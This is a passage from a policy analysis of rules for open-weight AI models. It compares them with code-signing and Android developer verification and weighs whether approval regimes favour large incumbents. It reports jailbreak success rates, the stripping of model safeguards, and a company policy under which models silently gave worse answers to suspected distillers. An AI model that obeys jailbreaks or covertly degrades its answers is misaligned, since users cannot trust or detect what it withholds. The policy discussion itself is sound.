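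His proposal for cloud companies is more doubtful. Any model distributed through an American cloud would have to pass a minimum safety test, such as refusing enough harmful requests. CAISI's tests show why this appeals to him. DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, while comparable American models complied with 8%. But a customer can rent a bare machine and upload a copy of an approved model with its safeguards removed. The test would improve the models in the clouds' own catalogues, which is useful for ordinary businesses but would do little to stop criminals.

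European law goes somewhat further. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. But it doesn't settle what to do about models stripped of their safeguards, since such models are not illegal in themselves.

#### Procurement bans

Governments have the clearest authority over what they use themselves. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. In July, the Department of Homeland Security used its own powers to order DeepSeek removed from federal civilian IT systems, but it didn't publish the order until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

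The bills in Congress would cover more developers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep all models from "foreign adversary" countries off federal systems. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would also stop agencies from buying software built on a restricted model. An American company that built its software on a restricted model it had downloaded for free could then lose its government customers.

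Such a ban requires knowing which models a product contains. Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee spent seven months investigating how American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the programming tool Cursor), used Chinese models. They found that much of this use was hard to track, because people can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products. Their November report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

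These rules may protect government data, and they give suppliers that want federal contracts a reason to keep better records. They don't reduce the danger from an attacker who uses the same model. Most of the rules also select models by country of origin, so a copy of one of Meta's models with its safeguards removed would pass a ban on Chinese AI.

#### Identity checks for computing power

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model. The proposal never took effect, and Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order removed the basis for the reporting duty.

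House members have since proposed related controls. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips through the cloud, and the ENFORCE Act would let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems themselves.

An identity check gives investigators a name after a crime, and it may discourage people who need a lot of computing power and don't want to be found. But customers can use stolen identities or rent through a middleman. Smugglers have evaded even checks on physical chips. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025.

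### The case against wider duties

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

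The closest precedent is a 1999 ruling by a federal appeals court that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Model weights may have a weaker claim to protection as speech, because programmers read source code to learn how something works and hardly anyone can read weights that way. If courts treat weights as speech, past decisions on censorship suggest that officials would have to decide quickly whether to allow publication, and that developers would have to be given prompt access to a judge.

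Restrictions would also affect lawful users. Just Security, arguing against export controls on open models, warned that they would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access without addressing misuse inside the United States. The harm would be serious in countries with little computing power of their own. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud centres, and that only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. Researchers elsewhere can download a small model and run it locally, but they might not pass an American company's checks.

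Broad rules may move downloads to other hosts rather than reduce them. Fedasiuk himself says that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are available from dozens of mirrors, sites that carry the same files, and that strict American rules could push developers to Chinese hosts that don't screen anything. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in August (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*), so a ban on hosting them would give many users a reason to go elsewhere. If they left, American officials would know less about who was using which models.

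Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organisations in a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models, as Sharma reported. All three have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models, Microsoft rents them computers, and Meta has published models of its own. But the number and variety of signatories suggest that broad restrictions would harm many organisations besides a few Chinese developers.

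### Who should check what hosts distribute

Critics of export controls can still support some duties for hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning controls that fail, but argues that companies providing access to models are often best positioned to act against misuse. Requiring hosts to scan for malware, remove impersonators and label altered models would leave people free to publish and would cost a large host relatively little.

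Fedasiuk answers the displacement argument by saying that American companies shouldn't distribute something just because criminals can find it elsewhere. He calls it "untenable" that nobody is responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models, and expects better rules to deter casual attackers but not the most sophisticated ones. Civitai's experience partly supports him. Users who wanted the banned models could turn to another well-known host, so a rule that applied to both sites would have made the models harder to find.

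Scanning a model's files for malware doesn't show whether the model is too capable to distribute. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A model can help with an attack like this without containing malware, so a host's scan may find nothing wrong.

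MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the federal safety review to include open-weight models. Officials could not test two million models, but only a few are near the frontier at any time. A host could hold back the weights of a new near-frontier model for a few days while an agency such as CAISI tested them, if the developer agreed to upload them there first. American developers might agree if the review was quick and its rules were public. A Chinese developer could publish at home on the same day. The test would then come too late to stop the release, but the agency could still warn the people whose software the model could attack.

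## What happened when software makers had to identify themselves

AI developers have only recently had to identify themselves, so there is little direct evidence of what this achieves, but ordinary software has a longer history of identity checks. For many years Windows has treated a program more favourably if a recognised authority has verified its publisher's identity. Browsers used to display the verified names of the companies behind some websites, and Google is now extending an identity requirement to nearly all Android apps.

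### Signed programs on Windows

Software companies sign programs much as AI developers sign model files, but with a certificate that names the company. To get one, a company applies to a certificate authority, a business that Windows trusts to check identities. The authority checks that the company exists, then issues a certificate containing the company's name and public key, signed with the authority's own key. Windows can then trace the program to the company and show the user a verified publisher. Windows usually runs unsigned programs too, after a warning.

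In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras studied how criminals get the benefits of a signature without revealing who they are. They started with files that Symantec's antivirus software had detected, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. This left 189 malicious programs with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. If a certificate had also signed harmless programs, the researchers inferred that criminals had stolen a real company's key or infected its computers. If it had signed only malware, they suspected that a certificate authority had issued it to the criminals.

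| How criminals got the signature | Certificates | Later revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a software company's key | 72 | 11 |
| Impersonated a real company or person | 22 | 9 |
| Used a shell company | 5 | 4 |
| Infected a developer's computer | 3 | Not given |

The method was unclear for the other nine. Most of the certificates therefore named somebody who had nothing to do with the malware, such as a Korean delivery company. Kim and colleagues wrote to 23 companies whose keys criminals seemed to have stolen. Eight replied, and five of those had not known about the abuse. The names helped the researchers find and warn victims but did not lead to the criminals.

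Soon criminals could buy certificates that identified them as someone else. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 internet forums and found four main vendors of certificates. A standard certificate cost a few hundred dollars, and one requiring stricter identity checks cost a few thousand. One vendor opened an online shop that displayed its stock, so the researchers checked it every five minutes for 104 days. In that time the shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150, often within a day of listing them.

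The same researchers collected 14,221 correctly signed malicious programs, mostly from 2017, which carried 1,163 certificates. They could reliably date when 603 of these certificates were used to sign malware, and about 45% of the 603 were used this way within a month of being issued. Thieves could steal a key at any point in a certificate's life, so this early peak suggests that authorities had issued many of the certificates directly to criminals or their suppliers.

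Five of the certificates matched the shop's stock by date, issuing authority and country. All five named young British companies, some about a month old, and none seemed to be mainly a software business. The vendor had either set up shell companies or impersonated real ones. An offender who buys a name like this is about as hard to sue as an anonymous one, so p in the earlier incentive formula hardly rises.

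The apparent shift from stolen keys to bought certificates may be partly due to how researchers identified theft. Kim and colleagues assumed a certificate was stolen if it had also signed harmless programs, but Kozák and colleagues point out that criminals had begun signing harmless programs first to build a good reputation with Windows. One vendor charged $800, twice the normal price, for certificates that already had a reputation.

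#### Newer evidence

The problem has persisted. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious files and found 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that had been used to sign malware. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of these certificates. The figure in the 2017 study was 24%, but that sample was so much smaller that the difference doesn't prove the problem got worse.

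Industry rules forbid certificate authorities to issue new certificates to anyone known to have intentionally signed suspect code. In a 2021 case, the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates, but the attacker then got 16 more from it under fake identities. Other applicants made tiny changes to a company's name, such as replacing a capital I with a lowercase l or inserting an invisible character.

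Certificate authorities also depend on official records of varying quality. Russia, Armenia and Vietnam were the most common countries for certificates issued to fake companies, although Armenia ranked only 85th among the countries of honest publishers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that criminals choose countries with weak checks. An international register of AI developers would have the same problem if it treated every country's company records as equally reliable.

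In their data, which ended in 2024, certificates from Microsoft were rarely abused, and they suggested that Microsoft might be especially good at preventing abuse. In May 2026, however, Microsoft (2026) announced that it had disrupted Fox Tempest, a group that signed malware for other criminals. The group had used hundreds of accounts to create more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the certificates lasted only 72 hours and that Microsoft thought the group had very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity checks.

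Microsoft revoked the certificates, sued, seized the group's web domain and took hundreds of virtual machines offline, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Disrupts Malware Signing Service Used By Ransomware Groups*. Microsoft could do this because it ran the signing service and had a court's help. Those named on the certificates were probably victims too.

Having to give a name may still have kept some criminals from signing their programs. In the 2017 study, only about one in 67 of the samples that Symantec's software detected carried any signature. But Windows also ran unsigned programs, so those criminals could carry on without a signature.

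### Company names in the browser

An ordinary website certificate shows only that whoever runs the site controls its web address. An authority issuing an Extended Validation certificate also verifies the company's legal identity. Browsers used to show the company's name and country beside the address, so that a bank's customers might notice the name missing from a fake site.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people noticed the verified names. The researchers, who worked at Google, studied people using its Chrome browser in everyday life, on a scale many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study. Chrome showed the names as usual to one group and hid them from another. If people relied on the names, some of the second group should have hesitated or left, but most measures of their behaviour did not change. Google moved the names out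 of Chrome's address bar later that year.

The experiment used genuine sites, so it didn't measure how many people a fake would deceive. But a missing name can protect only people who notice that it's missing. A verified badge on a model host has the same weakness. People downloaded the fake OpenAI model even though it came from an unfamiliar account.

A name can also mislead people who do look at it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. He could legally use the name because the payments company Stripe was incorporated in Delaware, and American states keep separate company registers. Carroll paid $100 to register the company and $77 for an Extended Validation certificate. Browsers that displayed the company name and country showed the same text for his site as for the real Stripe, although the web addresses differed.

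Carroll's company really existed, so nobody had made a mistake in checking it. The check confirmed that there was a company called Stripe, but customers wanted to know whether this was the Stripe they knew. An investigator could at least have started from the Kentucky registration, whereas an ordinary certificate would have given only a web address. But a fraudster could avoid leaving a registration record by using an ordinary certificate, since browsers also opened sites that had one.

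### Android developer verification

Google's new rule for Android is stricter because most phones will block normal installation of apps from unregistered developers. Developers must give Google their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. They must also register their apps. Google checks who the developer is but does not review the app's content during this process, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer*.

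The rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will begin extending it worldwide in January 2027, starting with the same stores. Over the following months it will spread to every source of apps, including websites and open-source catalogues.

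There are several ways around it:

- Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without paying a fee or showing a government ID. They can share their apps with up to 50 devices, a cap that Google recently raised from 20.
- Users can allow unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. They have to change a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours, according to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*.
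- Developers and experienced users can install an app from a computer with a tool called Android Debug Bridge.
- Devices without Google's certification are exempt. Sharma (2026), in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, gives the example of LineageOS, an independent version of Android.

The last exemption covers few devices outside China. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, estimates that more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

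#### Google's evidence

Google wants to "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors", according to its *Android developer verification timeline*. Its main evidence is that malware is 90 times more prevalent in sideloaded sources (those outside the usual app stores) than on Google Play, according to a summary by daily.dev.

The number shows that sideloading is riskier, but not that naming developers would make it safer. Google Play also scans and reviews apps, so its lower rate could come from those checks. Criminals may also distribute an app elsewhere if they expect it to fail Google's checks. Google has an interest in the result because it runs the largest Android store outside China, and the new rule requires developers who use only rival stores to register with it.

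Google reported with its November announcement that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for more than 99% of Android installations. These figures measure participation and provide little evidence about malware, because a criminal's app can do a lot of damage with a tiny share of installations.

The rule has been in force for only about nine weeks, and only in four countries. A good independent test would compare infections there with those in similar countries, before and after September 30. It would also have to count harm from every source, including registered apps and fake websites, to see whether criminals had just switched methods. Even then, a fall in infections might be due more to the 24-hour wait than to developers identifying themselves, because the wait gives the target of a phone scam time to reconsider, whoever made the app.

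Experience with code signing suggests that criminals will try to buy or steal verified accounts. If a verified Android account costs $400, about what a code-signing certificate cost in 2017, a gang that needs a new one every week will pay roughly $21,000 a year. That would deter many amateurs but probably not a gang that empties bank accounts. It would still be an improvement for sideloaded apps, where an offender can now start again under a new username for free.

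#### The objections

The campaign Keep Android Open objects to requiring developers to pay a fee, provide government ID and sign a contract with Google. It also quotes F-Droid, which calls the rule an "existential threat". The campaign wrongly says on its website that there is no opt-out. There are exceptions, but they are of little use to F-Droid, because an app with thousands of users can't rely on an account capped at 50 devices, and many people will give up if they have to wait a day to install something.

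A volunteer who has never used Google's store will therefore have to give Google their legal name or lose most of their potential users. This is a particular problem for someone who makes an app for political dissidents and has good reason to stay anonymous. Google says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes, and it has published a guide for open-source catalogues. This addresses the inconvenience of registering, but not the objection to giving Google a name.

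### How far the comparison goes

Identifying developers is more useful when somebody can also act against copies already in circulation. Google can often disable a harmful app on people's phones. A certificate authority can revoke a developer's certificate from a date it chooses, and Windows should then stop trusting programs signed with that certificate after that date.

Revocation often fails. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that authorities sometimes set the wrong revocation date, which left malware with a valid signature, and that news of a revocation did not always reach users' computers. In the 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues found that 24% of the 1,354 revoked certificates they checked had a revocation date too late to cover all the malware. Authorities probably can't revoke another 3,789 abused certificates, mostly because their own certificates, which they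 would need to confirm the revocation, have expired.

Downloaded weights don't have even this imperfect remedy, because people can run a model offline with software that never checks whether the developer has revoked its signature. They may also not want to check. Malware runs on the computer of a victim who wants Windows to block it, but a criminal runs a model on their own computer and would turn off any feature that blocked it. The evidence from software therefore applies well to fake or tampered models, whose users want protection, but poorly to models that people misuse on purpose.

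Naming may also work better for the largest AI developers than it did for software makers. A shell company and a few hundred dollars are enough to get a certificate, but a $140 million training run involves chip suppliers, a data centre and many employees, so it is much harder to hide behind a borrowed name. Someone like Audnai, who needs only a username and a cheap modification, has far more in common with the malware authors.

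## Whether approval favours large incumbents

The developers that governments can most easily identify are also the ones best able to afford an approval process. OpenAI could send technical experts to Washington while it waited to release GPT-5.6 more widely, but a start-up with ten employees may have nobody to send. People who say that AI regulation protects big companies may mean any of four things:

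- **Compliance costs.** Lawyers, tests and audits can cost a small company almost as much as a large one.
- **Delay.** A company that is waiting for permission still has to pay its staff and rent its computers.
- **Official discretion.** When officials decide case by case, it helps to know them.
- **Influence over the rules.** Large companies may persuade officials to write rules that suit them.

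### Costs that don't shrink with the company

Suppose an approval regime costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion a year and 20% for one that makes $10 million. The smaller company might have to do without eight engineers paid $250,000 each.

A law can avoid most of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The assumed $2 million would be less than 0.4% of such a company's revenue, and even $10 million would be less than 2%. A company just above the threshold would still bear a heavier burden relative to its size than Google, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million would avoid most of the cost.

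### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how such burdens affect competition comes from a privacy law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers.

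Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%. The usual measure of concentration adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares, giving 1,000 for ten equal companies and 5,000 for two. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3% higher after first rising by 25.3%.

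The suppliers' compliance costs may have had little to do with this. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest they may have favoured large ones because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. Customers could treat AI models the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that leaving open models out of the White House's review could push customers towards closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A small developer exempted from review would then avoid its cost but lose some customers.

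Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group because the GDPR covers any website that serves Europeans. They place most weight on the early drop, three-quarters of which happened within two days of the deadline. The later recovery could be due to ordinary industry growth, or to websites noticing that regulators were issuing few fines. A licence that a developer needs before release would not become easier to ignore in this way.

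Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a bigger effect on small products. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

Few people had used the apps that disappeared, so the missing new apps were probably the greater loss. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, which suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, a new cost should mainly deter the apps nobody wanted. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they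 get from apps beyond what they pay. This estimate excludes privacy benefits that users don't notice.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not include developers who had given up altogether.

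The number of new apps had begun to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been planning ahead, but a market that was already slowing would show much the same pattern. Apple's store had a similar fall, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely cause, but an industry-wide slowdown remains possible. The study also doesn't show that large app developers gained what small ones lost.

These results probably apply better to people who modify models than to companies that train them. Hobbyists who fine-tune models, like people who make small apps, spend little and can't know in advance whether anyone will want what they make. A modest compliance cost could stop many of these projects, including some good ones, but it would matter much less to a company spending $140 million on a training run.

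### Delay

The federal review can take up to 30 days. A start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month would use up a sixth of its money in that time, while a large company could keep selling its previous model.

The conditions of the review could make it more expensive. Nolan reports that submitted models are to stay in high-security environments, apparently with limited access even for the developer's employees. A company with only one model might have to stop work during the review, while a laboratory with several could reassign its staff.

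Delay can also hurt the leading developers. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not. The best open-weight model is roughly three months behind the best closed ones, so a 30-day review that delayed only the leaders would shorten their lead by about a third. They would lose less if their followers learn by distilling the leaders' models, because the followers would have to wait for those models too.

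In this case the review would burden the three leading companies and help their rivals, some of which are just as rich. Whether delay protects incumbents therefore depends on which companies are delayed.

### Secret rules and private contacts

An unpublished rule favours the companies that know its contents. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House framework. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate".

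Reports differ on how far the administration excluded other companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. But Forlini reported that several smaller companies had attended the August meeting at the White House, and an official told Axios that the administration was talking to many more companies than the three that had commented. These accounts are compatible, since a company could attend the meeting without having seen the draft. The three laboratories still had an advantage, because they could ask for changes before the framework was finished.

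Even companies that took part may not know exactly what the rules mean. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", although both terms help determine which models are covered. According to a description quoted by Axios, the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A company with regular contacts in Washington can ask whether its next model is covered, but a start-up without them may have to guess.

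The organisations that asked the White House to publish the framework made this argument on behalf of smaller and open-source laboratories, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That group wants stronger federal AI rules, while another signatory, the R Street Institute, is a think tank that usually opposes regulation. Its researcher Adam Thierer called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Because the two groups disagree about how much to regulate AI, their shared objection to secrecy is more persuasive than a complaint from one side would be.

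The letter describes a plausible harm but gives no example of a company that has lost business because of it. For now, most small developers would not have to submit a model. The secrecy matters more to a small company whose next model might be covered, because neither the company nor its investors can plan for a review they know nothing about.

They may have to wait some time. The administration reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy, the non-profit that sued for the framework, but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

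Official discretion doesn't always favour large companies. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, one of the largest developers. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out Protect Democracy's case and says the administration has retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the administration, so its account is not neutral. If that account is right, discretion benefits companies on good terms with officials, whatever their size. But size helps a company survive a decision against it. Anthropic went 18 days without its two newest models and could still sell older ones, whereas a start-up with a single model would have had nothing to sell.

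Companies that run approved channels also have discretion over how they serve users. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy under which its models could give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The company had a security reason to resist distillation but also a commercial reason to hold back competitors, and users who got a worse answer had no way of knowing why. Konwinski also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Databricks, which sells tools for building AI systems with open models.

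### Lobbying, and whether it worked

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to introduce AI licensing in 2023, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing and export controls. Both companies sell hosted access to closed models, so they could gain from rules that are harder for open-weight developers to follow.

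Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Their main worry was that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals over others. Capture can therefore mean blocking a law as well as helping to write one. The interviews are good evidence of how influence might work, but they can't show that it changed a particular rule.

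To show that a rule helped incumbents because they had lobbied for it, someone would have to establish three things: that the companies asked for a provision, that officials adopted it because of them, and that competitors then did worse than they otherwise would have. The evidence on recent AI rules does not go that far:

| Rule | Did large companies seek to influence it? | Did they change it? | Did competitors suffer? |
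|---|---|---|---|
| The licensing proposals of 2023 | Yes, Altman asked for licences | Congress passed no such law | No effect to measure |
| The White House framework | Yes, three laboratories commented on a draft | Outsiders can't compare the drafts | Not known |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies and investors took positions on it | The final text exempts small developers from the heaviest duties | Too early, since its main duties begin in January 2027 |

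A rule can also favour large closed developers even if nobody intended it to. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take measures against the misuse or dangerous modification of their models, and to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be traced back to it. A company can monitor how customers use a model it hosts, but not how people use copies they run from published weights. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites the bill as an example of requirements that the most capable open-weight models could not meet.

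Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make a similar objection in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They add that early versions of the RAISE Act could have applied to an open-source developer anywhere in the world if somebody ran its model in New York. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules for them. Nobel's co-author Chinmayi Sharma sits on a Microsoft committee on responsible AI, and Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. These interests are a reason to check the argument, but it is sound.

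A rule that requires monitoring may be justified even if it puts open developers at a competitive disadvantage. If monitoring is the only way to prevent a serious harm, a developer that can't monitor its model poses a greater risk than one that can, and a law that treated them identically would ignore that difference. The disadvantage is harder to justify when the open developer could have reduced the risk in another way, such as by testing how well its safeguards withstand fine-tuning.

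### Replies from supporters of regulation

Large companies often oppose regulation, which they should welcome if it were such a good way to keep competitors out. According to AI Frontiers, big technology companies objected when the Biden administration required developers to report safety test results, and they have resisted European requirements to test and document models.

Regulation burdens large companies, but they might still gain if it burdens their competitors more. A company's position on one rule is poor evidence of its position on another, because it could support a licence that keeps competitors out and oppose a reporting duty that exposes its own mistakes.

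The market was already concentrated before anyone needed approval. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and cites research finding that closed models account for about 80% of AI usage and 96% of revenue. Closed models therefore earn about six times as much as open ones for the same amount of use (96 ÷ 80, compared with 4 ÷ 20).

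Customers evidently have reasons other than regulation to stay with closed models. Brookings blames lock-in. A business that has built its software around one company's model may find it expensive to switch. Ramaswamy and Perault cite an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. If savings that large were available, many customers turned them down. Some were probably locked in, while others may have wanted better performance or support.

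Regulation could make this concentration worse, though it didn't create it. A new cost can do more damage in a market with three serious competitors than in one with thirty, because losing one of the three would leave customers with only two.

Supporters can also accept that a rule helps incumbents and argue that its safety benefits justify this. Suppose a rule raises prices by 1% in a market where customers spend $50 billion a year, so that they pay about $500 million more. If the rule also cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $500 million in expected harm a year, offsetting the higher prices. Protection for incumbents counts against a rule but isn't enough to reject it. A government should still prefer another rule if it can get the same safety with less damage to competition.

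### Remedies for smaller developers

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest remedy. A start-up could then work out whether its model is covered, and officials could still keep the test questions secret. Congress could require publication. According to Nolan, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, wants the public to be able to see and question that oversight.

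A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. The rules could require the agency to approve the model when the deadline passes unless it gives written reasons for taking longer. This would protect a start-up from an indefinite wait, but an agency with too few staff might let a dangerous model through. A safer version would allow one short extension for a model with worrying test results.

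The executive order does not offer appeals, which would let a company challenge a bad decision without knowing anyone in the White House. If appeals took months and required expensive lawyers, they would mostly help large companies, so a small developer needs a quick ruling from someone who did not make the original decision.

Shared testing directly addresses fixed costs. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release. This would add another fixed cost if each developer had to pay for its own. Ramaswamy and Perault propose a public institute that would give researchers and start-ups affordable access to computing power, data and evaluation tools. New York already has a similar project for research institutions, Empire AI, and California has passed a law to plan a public computing service, CalCompute.

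Running a test can be fairly cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 attempts would cost about $4,600. Much of the remaining expense is for designing good tests and paying specialists to interpret the results. A public laboratory could spread that expense over many developers, though it would need enough staff to prevent a queue.

Exemptions for open-source models are less reliable. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat openness as a number from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A regulator sets a threshold, θ, and a developer whose model is less open than θ pays a regulatory cost, p. The developer's total cost is

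cost of releasing the model + cost of running it + p (only if openness is below θ)

A more open model costs the developer more to release, because there is more to document and more risk to manage, but less to run, because users run it themselves. After weighing these costs against revenue, the developer may choose the level of openness it would have preferred without the rule, or it may choose exactly the threshold θ to qualify for the exemption.

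Qiu and colleagues find that developers of better models generally prefer to keep them closed because they can earn so much by selling access. Suppose publishing a model's weights exempts its developer from a $2 million compliance cost. A developer that would lose $1 million by publishing will do so, but one that would lose $100 million won't. The exemption therefore tends to encourage developers to publish weaker models and does little to create open competitors to the strongest ones.

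An open-source exemption covers large companies as well as small ones. Ramkumar names Nvidia among the open-model developers that the White House framework exempts, and Nvidia can easily afford a review. A government could help start-ups more precisely by paying for their tests.

### Where to set the threshold

Size thresholds are the most common remedy, but they conflict with the aim of controlling cheap models. The two tests for a large frontier developer in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, sort developers like this:

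| Developer | Large frontier developer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes | Passes both tests |
| A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue | No | Too little revenue, though it must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| A rich company that trains only smaller models | No | Too little training computation |
| DeepSeek, when it released V3 in December 2024 | No | Too little training computation |
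| Audnai | No | Modified somebody else's model |

DeepSeek's V3, a strong model, was trained with about one-thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. This was also below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Newer open models are much larger, so some may have passed 10^26, but training methods that need less computation will keep moving capable models below any fixed threshold.

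A legislature could lower the line to catch them. This table shows what a $2 million compliance cost would add to the cost of a training run, at the same chip price as in the earlier estimate of $140 million:

| Threshold (operations) | Cost of a training run at the threshold | $2 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 1.4% |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 14% |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 143% |

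At a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the compliance cost would deter hardly anyone who can afford the training. At 10^24 FLOP, which is low enough to include DeepSeek's V3, complying would cost more than training a model that just reaches the threshold. Even that threshold would miss people who only modify models. If the rules covered them too, someone who had spent $50 on fine-tuning would face a compliance cost 40,000 times as high.

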